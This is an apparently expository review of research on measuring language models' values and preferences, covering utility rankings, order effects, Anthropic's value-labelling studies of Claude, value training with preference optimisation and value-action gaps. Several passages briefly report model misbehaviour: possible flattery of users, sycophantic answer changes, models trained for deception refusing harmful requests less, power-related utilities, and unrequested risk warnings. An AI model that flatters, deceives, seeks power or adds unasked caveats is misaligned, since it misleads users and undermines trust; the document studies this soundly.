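Forcing a choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it stopped favouring some countries' lives over others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) similarly added "equal preference" and "depends" to the answers that 24 models could choose from. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

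Mazeika and colleagues reasonably reply that their method already detects indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the amount was raised to \$10,000 and the car when it was lowered to \$1,000. The researchers infer that always picking "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when forced to choose (Claude 3.5 Sonnet favours "B"). Pooling the answers from both orders turns this habit into an even split, and it made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

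*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. The researchers had models choose between risky options, then swapped the options' positions. When one option was plainly better, position decided the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons. When a higher expected return came with more risk, models picked the same position both times in 14% of comparisons. When the two options had equal estimated utility, they did so in 42%. A model choosing at random would pick the same position twice half the time, so models seem to start choosing by position roughly when the options' content stops affecting their choice.

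So order effects matter for close comparisons, such as those between lives in different countries, but they don't undermine the ranking as a whole. A small lean in a forced answer may be real, but treating it as an exchange rate greatly overstates how much it would affect the model's answers if the model could decline to choose.

An answer that depends on the order of the options is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between a car and \$3,000 should take \$3,100 over the car. If the model still answered "A" in both orders at \$3,100, \$4,000 and \$5,000, the method would record the car as equal to both \$3,000 and \$5,000, although the model surely prefers \$5,000 to \$3,000. No single utility function can fit all of those answers. It would be more accurate to say that the model has no settled view on how cars compare with money.

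Complete preferences would contain no such gaps. Decisiveness is a poor measure of completeness, though Mazeika and colleagues take the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of it. Their own definition counts indifference as a complete preference, so a model that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would meet it. A forced choice also can't reveal a gap directly, because "I can't compare these" isn't one of the allowed answers.

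### Changing the wording and the setting

The rankings stay largely the same under many superficial changes to the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long records of unrelated programming work. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

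Yet *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which someone deploys a model changes how it ranks countries. Deployment contexts may affect a model more than typing errors do, but the two results could agree even if they didn't. Suppose the utilities of all 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a change of context randomly shifts each one by about 0.2. The correlation between two contexts is then

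$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.96$$

Now take a group of countries whose utilities have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The same shifts give a correlation of

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.5$$

The model would rank the kayak far above the asteroid in every context, even if its ranking of the countries kept changing. A high correlation over all the outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable ranking of nationalities.

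A model may also interpret the options as two pieces of news, because each is worded as an observation about the world and the question is which "implied" state is better. News that firefighters have rescued ten people from a hotel also implies that the hotel caught fire. You might therefore prefer to hear that a charity had saved five people, even if you would save the ten when choosing which group lived. Similarly, a model could prefer one report of saved lives because of what else the report implies, without placing more value on those lives.

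Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. A model that already believes cancer has been cured might give the news of a cure a low utility, since nothing would change. They report little distortion of this kind in practice. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* includes "no change" as an outcome and sets its utility to zero in every context. This gives the utilities a common reference point. Pairwise choices alone can't supply one, because adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the predicted choices.

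### Does the ranking motivate anything?

A model could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and do nothing to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues give several pieces of evidence that models' rankings are more than summaries of their answers.

The researchers first looked at gambles. If \$0 has a utility of −1 and \$100 has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of −0.5. More capable models came closer to this pattern, even when the question didn't state the probabilities, as with the result of a coming election. The models also tended to value things as means to an end. In one of 20 small stories, Bob can work hard for a promotion or not, and his choice affects how likely he is to be promoted or burn out. More capable models' utilities for the two choices were more consistent with the choices' likely outcomes. They were much less consistent when the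 researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that hard work reduced Bob's chances of promotion.

The researchers also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probes did little better than chance. In larger models, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the choices. So large models internally represent how good an outcome is, though they might be representing how good *people* would find it. To learn whether this representation drives the choices, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices changed.

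The most direct test used open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the ranking isn't limited to questions answered with "A" or "B". But the fire was hypothetical, so the answers were still only stated preferences.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is more sceptical. The researchers confirmed that the seven newer models had consistent utilities, then used those utilities in behavioural experiments. The paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". A ranking can therefore fit a model's choices well but still be a poor guide to what would move the model to act.

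### What a utility function leaves out

Even a utility function that did motivate a model would lack some of what social scientists mean by a value system, because it doesn't distinguish what someone desires from what they find desirable. Researchers ask the model which of two states of the world it would prefer, and the numbers would look the same whether it answered from appetite or from principle. They could also ask which of the same two states is better. Any differences between the answers would be interesting, although a model trained to sound agreeable might answer both questions the same way.

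Utilities are also poorly suited to representing strict rules. If someone refuses to lie whatever the benefit, we could give lying a utility of minus infinity. But any plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of lying would then have an expected utility of minus infinity too. All such plans would tie, so we couldn't use their utilities to choose the one least likely to involve lying. Mazeika and colleagues mention the need for infinite values as a limitation, and accept that utilities are not enough for a complete account of value.

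The Thurstonian model's biggest omission is a set of named principles. Schwartz describes a person's priorities with ten values, while the Thurstonian model describes a language model's priorities with 500 means and 500 variances. If a language model ranks a fall in poverty above a kayak, we still don't know whether it cares about poor people or just places little value on boats. A value would be a pattern across many outcomes, which researchers would have to look for themselves.

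Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome for how much power it would give an AI, separated coercive from non-coercive power, and correlated the scores with each model's utilities. More capable models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave them coercive power. For non-coercive power, they found no clear trend with capability. The same approach would work for security or benevolence if a labeller scored every outcome for those values.

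*Utility Engineering* computed utilities for 150 American policy proposals, both for language models and for politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. A statistical analysis of the results found a single dimension, running roughly from left to right, that accounted for 74% of the variation. Most of the models sat close together on the left. This dimension is more like a value than 150 separate utilities are. But because Llama simulated all the politicians, it may partly reflect how Llama portrays American politics. The analysis also doesn't establish what the dimension measures, and people who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether it was equality, trust in government or party loyalty.

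## What values appear in a model's ordinary answers?

Researchers can look for values in a chatbot's replies to everyday requests, such as tidying up an email or helping to end a quarrel, which are more typical of its use than choices between hypothetical outcomes. This avoids a major worry about questionnaires, that the model may detect that it is being tested. But ordinary replies don't come with scores, so somebody has to read each one and decide which values it expresses, and two careful readers may disagree.

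### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week of February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. To filter out conversations that left little room for values, Claude 3.5 Haiku first sorted them all into four levels, from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I change careers?"). It kept the two more subjective levels, which held 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

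Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values on Claude's side of each conversation, in one to four words each. Its instructions covered values that Claude endorsed, introduced, or implied by redirecting a request. It had no fixed list to choose from, so the labels ranged from "clarity" to "filial piety". The average conversation got four labels, and only 1.4% got none.

This produced 3,307 different values. A program organised them by converting each label into numbers that represent its meaning and grouping labels with similar numbers. A language model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. The top level has five groups: practical values (31.4% of all labels), epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%).

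The researchers also ran their labeller on a few public conversations to show how it works. In one, a user asks for shorter titles for an online shop, and the chatbot supplies them. The labeller lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as the chatbot's values, though a good part of the "efficiency" comes from the user's request for concise titles. When the researchers told the labeller to count only values that the chatbot had explicitly stated, it found none.

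### What a frequency measures

The table covers Claude's five most common values and the users' top two. It shows the share of the subjective conversations in which each side expressed them:

| Value | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
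| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Claude surely tried to help in more than 23.4% of these conversations. The labeller seems to have named helpfulness only when it stood out, so the percentages show how often each value was noticeable enough to mention. The people who checked the labels also struggled to distinguish help that went further from the helpfulness everyone expects of an assistant.

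Claude's values look much more concentrated than the users'. Its five most common values make up nearly 24% of all its labels, while three quarters of its values each appeared in fewer than 1 in 2,500 conversations. Some of this contrast is real, since the researchers were comparing one assistant with many people. But the labeller also had different instructions for users. It counted only values they stated outright, and found none in 54.9% of conversations.

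Huang and colleagues argue that the commonest values are also the steadiest, and they connect this with Schwartz's requirement that a value apply across situations. They measured steadiness with the coefficient of variation:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is a value's average frequency across tasks and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Transparency had the lowest coefficient, 1.23, and helpfulness had 1.30. A coefficient above 1 means the standard deviation is larger than the average, so even Claude's steadiest values varied a lot from task to task. Common values also tend to look steadier in this comparison because chance affects their coefficients less. Chance alone produces a coefficient of about 1 for a value that appears about once per task on average, but only about 0.1 for one that appears a hundred times.

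### How the task and the user change the values

Below the top few labels, Claude's values depend heavily on the request. It expresses "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" when people ask about the ethics of technology. To find such links, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together, $O$, with how often they would if the two were unrelated, $E$:

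$$r = \frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}}$$

where $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the shares of the data belonging to the value and the task. They counted anything above 4.33 as significant. The link between historical accuracy and controversial events scored 24.55.

The score shows how confident we can be that a link exists, but it is a poor guide to how strong the link is. Suppose a value and a task each appear in 1% of 300,000 cases. We would expect them to appear together 30 times by chance. If they appear together 60 times, the score is about 5.5. With ten times as many cases, the same doubling would give a score of about 17.5. Huang and colleagues use these scores to call some links stronger than others, but a high score may only mean that the task was common.

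The values Claude expresses vary with the user as well as the task. Claude expressed one of the user's own values in 20.1% of conversations where it supported what the user valued, but in only 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Users who valued professionalism, for instance, got a reply labelled "professionalism" 69.1% of the time, about three times the usual rate. Claude might be responding to users' values as a good adviser would, or it might be flattering them. Huang and colleagues leave that question open.

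Some labels describe the text a user asked for. If someone asks for a prayer and Claude writes a devout one, the labeller may record "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether Claude holds that value in any sense. Claude's willingness to write the prayer shows only that it doesn't strongly object to religion.

### When Claude says no

Conversations in which Claude resists are more informative, because the value it expresses conflicts with what the user wants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given another prompt, classified each reply by how it treated the user's values. It labeled 42.7% of conversations as strong or mild support and 6.6% as "reframing", in which Claude takes a concern seriously but steers it elsewhere. It labeled 2.4% as mild resistance and 3.0% as strong resistance, which included every refusal.

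Users whom Claude strongly resisted tended to express values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful or explicit material. Claude responded with "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". It often supported "creative freedom" and often resisted it, probably depending on whether the user wanted a more fulfilling career or a violent story. Claude favours creative freedom but usually puts preventing harm first when the two conflict, which is about as close as ordinary conversations come to showing a ranking of values.

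Claude also put its values into words more often when it resisted or reframed. The values it stated outright were mostly ethical or intellectual, with "intellectual honesty" the most frequent at 2.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that these moments may reveal Claude's core priorities. A more mundane explanation is that Claude has to give a reason when it politely refuses, but not when it agrees.

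The older model Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted in 9.5% of its conversations, three times the rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This gap may have more to do with what people asked for than with the models, because people used them for different things. The researchers also compared models within two kinds of task, and Opus had the lower rate in both. In creative writing, its rate was 7.9%, against 9.4% in the main sample, which was mostly Sonnet. In software development, the rates were 0% and 0.7%.

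### Four axes

A list of 3,307 values is too long to compare models with. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, reduces it to four dimensions. The researchers merged the values by hand into 339 and sampled 309,815 subjective conversations from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in the twenty languages people use most with Claude, about 5,000 for each model in each language. A Claude model then marked which of the 339 values were present in each conversation.

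The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. In the usual version of this technique, a conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum:

$$a = \sum_v w_v x_v$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if the value is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w_v$ is a weight calculated so that a few axes capture as much of the variation as possible. If encouragement has a positive weight and accuracy a negative one, an encouraging reply falls towards one end of the axis and a precise reply towards the other.

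| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization |

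Together the axes capture about 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder's news article about the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, this is the variation that remained after the researchers had adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. If the 339 values had varied independently and by equal amounts, four axes would have captured only a little over 1%, so the values have some structure. Some of the 85% that the axes don't capture must be labelling error, and some must come from values that matter only in particular conversations.

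The axes also differ from the oppositions in Schwartz's circle. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and warmth. It joked more, and affirmed users' ideas more often. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth, and was likelier to challenge a false assumption or warn about a risk nobody had asked about. Opus 4.6 got to the point. The differences are small, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 sat 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 towards caution, which puts them 0.38 apart. If positions follow a bell curve, a random reply from Opus 4.7 will be the more cautious of the two about

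$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 61\%$$

of the time. Someone who used both models every day might notice. Someone who asked each of them one question probably wouldn't.

Claude's answers also varied by language, mostly on the axes for warmth and candor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

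That would matter a great deal to the person with the bad business plan. But polite language counted as a sign of warmth, and Hindi speakers have to choose between more and less polite words for "you", so a reply could seem warmer without being any kinder about the plan. Anthropic checked for this sort of bias by labelling 800 conversations it had translated into eight languages, but The Decoder reports that the company still can't rule it out. Anthropic also doesn't know whether the differences come from the amount of training text in each language, the kind of text, or a reasonable adjustment to how people talk.

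### A company reading its own models

In both studies, Anthropic used Claude to label the values in Claude's replies. Huang and colleagues recognise the risk that a model trained to be helpful may be inclined to find helpfulness in replies. They also think Claude may understand the principles behind its own replies better than other labellers would. In the second study, Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own replies and those of two closely related models.

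Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the results match what its staff and users say about the models. For example, staff had called Opus 4.7 transparent and humble, and the launch post for Sonnet 4.6 had described it as warm. This is a reasonable check on whether the axes measure anything, but The Decoder points out that it isn't independent, because Anthropic trained the models, described their characters and then measured them. Outsiders can't repeat the work because only Anthropic has the conversations.

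Fewer studies compare models from different companies. In a study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gave models from several developers scenarios in which two values conflicted, and counted the values in their responses. Claude models prioritized "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more consistently than the others. But that result comes from the scenarios in which the models disagreed most, so it overstates how much they differ in general.

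Researchers without access to Anthropic's data can still put their own questions to Claude. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 55 items from the World Values Survey twice, once as survey questions and once as requests for advice. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, out of 90 compared. This agrees with much of the questionnaire research. But Pourdavood chose items on which countries differ sharply, so the result provides little evidence about the clarity and thoroughness that dominate Claude's everyday replies.

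### Training a value into a model

Observing conversations can't show what would happen if a model expressed more of some value. Arora and colleagues tried to find out by training fifteen values into eight modest-sized open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families.

The researchers started from four public collections of paired answers, in which a person or a model had marked one answer in each pair as better. They used a small Mistral model to label the values in every answer. To make a training set for honesty, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed honesty and marked it as better, even if the original judge had preferred the other. The training sets ranged from 66,509 pairs for empathy to 637 for violence.

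They then used direct preference optimisation, a common form of post-training. For each pair, the training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the honest answer and $y^-$ is the other one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as training makes the honest answer more likely and the other answer less likely. With a low $\beta$, the probabilities have to move further for the same reduction, so the model can change more.

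Each trained model wrote 6,360 texts on political topics, including essays and deliberately bad raps, and the Mistral labeller counted the values in them. The researchers also tested what happened when they simply told a model to express the value. Averaged over the fifteen values, the target value appeared in this share of texts:

| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
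| Llama 3.1, before post-training | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral, before post-training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, after post-training | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the finished chat models, the training had almost no effect by itself. An instruction produced nearly all of the effect, and adding the training raised the figure by only a few points. Most of the study's other results come from models that had both, so they describe models that had been instructed to be honest or funny. In models that hadn't yet been through post-training, the instruction had no effect without the training.

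Some values took much better than others. With both methods and the standard setting of $\beta$, empathy appeared in 71% of texts and justice in 50%, but engagement in only 2%. The amount of data doesn't explain this. Justice had 3,590 pairs, while curiosity had 15,758 and reached only 14%. (The paper's discussion puts curiosity's data at over 150,000, which conflicts with its own table.)

### What moved with it

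Models trained to express one value usually expressed others too. Those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. This pattern slightly resembles Schwartz's circle, where neighbouring values go together, but it may only reflect words with similar meanings, since a labeller that calls a text "just" will probably call it "fair" as well.

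Deception and violence hardly appeared in the labels on the models' political essays. Chat models trained for deception mostly expressed transparency and accountability, perhaps because their earlier training still had more influence. Yet when Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful requests, those trained for deception or violence refused less often than the originals, a change that the essay labels had not shown.

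Training for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made models refuse more often. Training for creativity made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, even more so than training for violence or deception. Perhaps a model trained to be creative treats a dangerous request as a writing exercise.

The researchers also tested the replies for humanlike language, with one of OpenAI's models as the judge. All fifteen kinds of training made models more empathetic and more inclined to validate the user's feelings. Models trained for humor also claimed to have a body. Arora and colleagues worry that training models for desirable values also makes them flatter users. That may be right, but the increase occurred with values as different as legality and humor, which suggests that the values weren't the cause. All the training sets came from the same four collections of chatbot answers, and any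 training on those might make a model more soothing. Training a model on randomly chosen pairs from the same collections would help to settle this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

The experiment is also somewhat circular, because the same Mistral model picked the training examples and counted the values afterwards. If it used an odd definition of empathy, the trained models would have learned that definition and scored well for matching it.

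### Do readers see the same values?

The labeller did worst on empathy. Arora and colleagues took 100 examples from each training set and showed each one to three people. Each example came with four possible values, including the target, and people could tick any number of them or none. At least one of the three people ticked the target in 99% of examples for violence, 84% for honesty and 38% for empathy.

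The average over all fifteen values was about 77%. That sounds fairly good, but the three readers often disagreed. In 46% of examples, there was no answer that all three had given. In the other 54%, their shared answer included the target about 77% of the time. Putting these figures together gives a rough breakdown:

- All three readers saw the target value in about 42% of examples.
- One or two of them saw it in about 35%.
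- None of them saw it in about 23%.

The 46% isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because three readers would count as having nothing in common even if two of them agreed. But for more than a third of the texts, readers disagreed about whether the value was there.

The researchers also measured how much two readers' choices overlapped by dividing the number of labels both had ticked by the number either had ticked. If one reader ticks honesty and fairness and another ticks only honesty, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap ranged from 0.37 for discretion to 0.67 for violence. Empathy scored 0.53, higher than most, so readers agreed reasonably well about those texts, but they often agreed that the empathy was absent. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect every chatbot to sound understanding, so they don't count it as empathy. Readers often ticked "engagement" instead of curiosity,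 perhaps because both show up as follow-up questions.

Huang and colleagues reported a far better result. Their reviewers accepted Claude's labels for 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much stronger than the small Mistral model, so it should do better, but the test was also easier. The reviewers saw the labels and the labeller's reasoning, and judged whether they described the conversation fairly. Agreeing that a reply shows "clarity" is easy once someone has suggested it. The researchers also didn't measure whether their six reviewers agreed with each other, which they call a limitation.

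Other labels have done worse when researchers checked them against people's judgements. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested general and specialised models on statements whose values psychologists had already identified. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a value was relevant only 79.8% of the time. Labels in the older datasets that Han and colleagues checked did far worse.

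Readers sometimes disagree about which values an answer shows without any of them being wrong. If a chatbot tells a woman to stop lending money to her brother, one reader may see self-respect and another may see coldness towards family, probably in part because their own values differ. Some researchers now model each reader separately instead of looking for one correct label. A chatbot's value profile therefore depends partly on who reads its answers. A Claude model may produce a different profile from the one a panel of grandmothers in Lagos would produce from the same conversations.

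### Scoring a text for and against

A bare label also doesn't show whether a text supports or opposes a value, or how strongly. Ye, Xie and colleagues try to fix this with a method they call *generative psychometrics*, which turns free text into something like questionnaire items.

A language model first breaks a long text into short statements that each express one attitude of the writer, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A second model, which the researchers trained for the job, then decides whether each statement is relevant to a given value. If it is, the statement gets a score:

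$$w = P(\text{support}) - P(\text{oppose})$$

If the model assigns a statement a 90% chance of supporting universalism and a 5% chance of opposing it, the statement scores 0.85. The writer's score for universalism is the average over all relevant statements.

This method has a clear advantage over older programs that count words. In one blog post, a pupil wrote about his deskmate and about picking up money. A word-counting program counted the word "money" as a sign that he valued power. It also missed his delight at a teacher's praise, which the new method treated as a sign that he valued achievement.

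The researchers tested the method on 791 blogs before using it on models. Men's and women's average scores differed in the directions that earlier psychological research had found, and a map of the ten values looked roughly like Schwartz's circle, although conservation was out of place. They also report that 86.6% of the individual scores agreed with the blogger's overall average. That figure is inflated because each score is part of the average it is compared with. If a blogger made only one statement relevant to tradition, its score would be the average, so the two would always agree.

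The comparison with the word-counting program is less encouraging. For the four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores for the same group correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, correlations of about 0.04 in either direction easily arise by chance. Ye and colleagues describe the correlations as weak but in the expected direction, though a fairer description is that the two methods hardly agree. Errors in the word-counting program may be the reason, but then the comparison still can't support the new method.

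They then scored what 17 language models wrote and reported that this gave more valid results than questionnaires. They also found that Geert Hofstede's dimensions predicted a model's safety better than Schwartz's values did. Models that scored higher on long-term orientation tended to have higher safety scores, while those that scored higher on "masculinity", Hofstede's term for an emphasis on competition and success, tended to have lower ones. With only 17 models, though, a few unusual ones could produce this pattern.

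### Do human categories fit?

Schwartz's ten values cover the needs of human groups, but a chatbot doesn't belong to one, get hungry or have status to protect. Huang and colleagues found that every value on Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists had some equivalent among Claude's 3,307 value labels, though the match could be loose. "Stimulation", for example, became intellectual curiosity and playfulness. Claude's labels matched the human lists less well. Over half were practical or epistemic, and few of the human lists they examined included values like logical coherence.

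One response is to build a list of values from the models' own words, as psychologists have used dictionaries to build lists for people. Pablo Biedma and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called ValueLex. They prompted more than thirty models to name the values that guided them, then used factor analysis and similarity of meaning to group the words into three dimensions: competence, character and integrity. Competence covers being capable and serving the user, and integrity covers professional and ethical standards. The researchers then had the models complete unfinished sentences and scored the endings on these dimensions, to compare models that differed in size and training.

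ValueLex asks models what they value, so it has the usual problems of stated values. For example, a model that has learned to describe itself as a competent assistant will supply words like "competent". In 2025 Haoran Ye and colleagues proposed a *generative psycho-lexical approach* that doesn't ask models what they value. They collected attitudes from text that models had written, used a language model to name the values behind them, and grouped the values that rose and fell together. The five resulting groups were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

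They report that their list did better than Schwartz's in all three of their tests. It fitted the structure of the models' scores more closely, predicted the models' safety more accurately, and worked better as a target for training. The first result is unsurprising, since they derived the list from models. The second is more impressive, because a list that merely summarised how models write might not have predicted which ones were safe. But rule-following and risk-taking are close to what people mean by safety in a chatbot, so the list had an advantage there too.

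The two lists don't match very well. Both include competence, and integrity overlaps with social responsibility, but ValueLex has no dimension for risk. Neither list yet has nearly as much evidence behind it as Schwartz's circle.

A more basic objection is that competence and helpfulness may not be values at all. A call-centre worker who is patient and clear on the phone may just be doing what the job requires. Developers also put helpfulness in writing as a requirement, and Anthropic's summary of Claude's constitution lists it among the main properties the company wants Claude to have. If a model is helpful because its developer trained it to be, then finding "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations may show only that the training worked.

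Whether helpfulness is one of Claude's values depends more on whether it works like a value than on where it came from. It applies across many situations, and it has a place in a ranking, because Claude stops helping when a request is harmful enough. The constitution gives guidance on weighing helpfulness against other values, and says help should come from "genuine care". But if Claude helps because it cares about the user, then care is the value and helpfulness is mostly a means of acting on it.

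We could follow the call-centre worker home and see whether she is patient with her children, but a chatbot is always at work, so its character is very hard to separate from its job. For comparison, researchers could give the same labeller replies from human careers advisers, librarians and helpline staff. If "helpfulness", "professionalism" and "clarity" were the most common labels for them as well, those labels would mostly describe the work of answering other people's questions, and the values that set Claude apart would be among the less common ones.

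## Do a model's values guide what it does?

A chatbot can write warmly about caring for its users without that care affecting what it does. Social scientists expect a value to motivate the person who holds it, at least some of the time. If the same is true of a model, its stated values should help us predict its choices.

Researchers test this by asking a model how much it favours something, then giving it a separate choice in which that thing is at stake. They usually report a large gap between what the model says and what it chooses. Much of the gap seems to come from the choices they offered, but there is also some evidence that a model's description of itself can change while its behaviour stays the same.

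### Endorsing a value and choosing an action

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested seven models on 56 specific values from Schwartz's survey, such as social power and loyalty. They placed each value in 132 settings, each pairing one of twelve countries with one of eleven topics, such as work in India. To find a model's stated value, they asked how far it agreed with the value or resembled someone who held it, and averaged its answers to eight versions of the prompt. In a separate prompt, the model chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model had written both actions in advance.

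The researchers reduced each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and measured the match with a score called F1, which is 1 when the two always match. GPT-4o mini did best, with 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, with 0.18. These scores look terrible, but that is partly because of how F1 works here:

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b+m}$$

In this formula, $b$ is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and $m$ is the number of mismatches. The formula leaves out cases in which the model endorsed a value and then acted on it, although these are by far the most common. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance lowers the scores. The seven models' choices conflicted with their statements in only 14% to 19% of cases.

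For GPT-4o mini, they conflicted in 1,144 of 7,392 cases. Working backwards from its F1 score gives roughly this breakdown:

| | Chose the action expressing the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the value | 5,508 | 415 |
| Rejected the value | 729 | 740 |

The model's statements and choices conflicted in 15.5% of cases. If they had been unrelated, about 29% would have conflicted, so its statements help to predict its choices. But when the model rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about half the time.

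Some of the conflicts between models' stated values and their chosen actions are doubtful. In one, a model rejected social power at work in India, then chose the action of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to deadlines. A good manager does all of that without wanting to dominate people. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but preferred criticising members of its religious group to supporting them "in every instance". Many loyal people would also refuse to give such unconditional support. Human reviewers judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions to be correct. If the other 12% expressed the wrong value, bad labels could account for much of the gap between stated values and actions.

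### The same test on people

*Knowing But Not Doing* gave ten models and 47 people the same two tests. Both groups filled in a 40-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then chose among four actions in scenarios based on Reddit posts. GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 wrote each action to express one of Schwartz's ten values. Each value's score on the second test was the share of chosen actions written to express it. Across the ten values, the questionnaire scores and choice scores correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

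This doesn't show that models are worse than people, because with only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8. We also can't compare either number with the usual correlations from psychology. The one between hedonism and drinking, for example, measures whether people who rate hedonism higher than others also drink more, while the new figures measure whether the values with the highest ratings also win most often.

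Any two of the ten models made almost the same choices, with a correlation of at least 0.99. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices, even though individual people differed a great deal. Some options were probably better advice than others, which is a simpler explanation than so many different models independently acquiring the average American's priorities.

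In one scenario, a father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The boy's other parent thought they had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to go over the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Most advisers would probably propose the meeting, even if they care a lot about fun or tradition. If the sensible option keeps expressing the same value, advisers will often choose that value whatever their own priorities. The gap between the questionnaire and the choices will then partly measure how well GPT-4o and Qwen can make each value sound reasonable.

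Models can act on a value when someone tells them to. Four of the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average when asked to pick the action that best reflected a named value. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and 6.6% for achievement. The researchers call this drop "role-play resistance", but it could also be good role-play, since even a very ambitious person doesn't always take the most ambitious option.

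### From questionnaires to card games

The actions in both studies were sentences written to express a value, so a model could recognise the value much as it might in a questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used tasks that looked quite different, but they studied personality traits, so their results bear on values only indirectly.

Twelve models completed a Big Five personality test and a questionnaire about self-control. The models then decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, matched names from different social groups with good and bad words, and said how confident they were in their answers to factual questions. They also answered moral dilemmas before and after learning that the user disagreed. If a model changed its answer to agree with the user, the researchers counted that as sycophancy.

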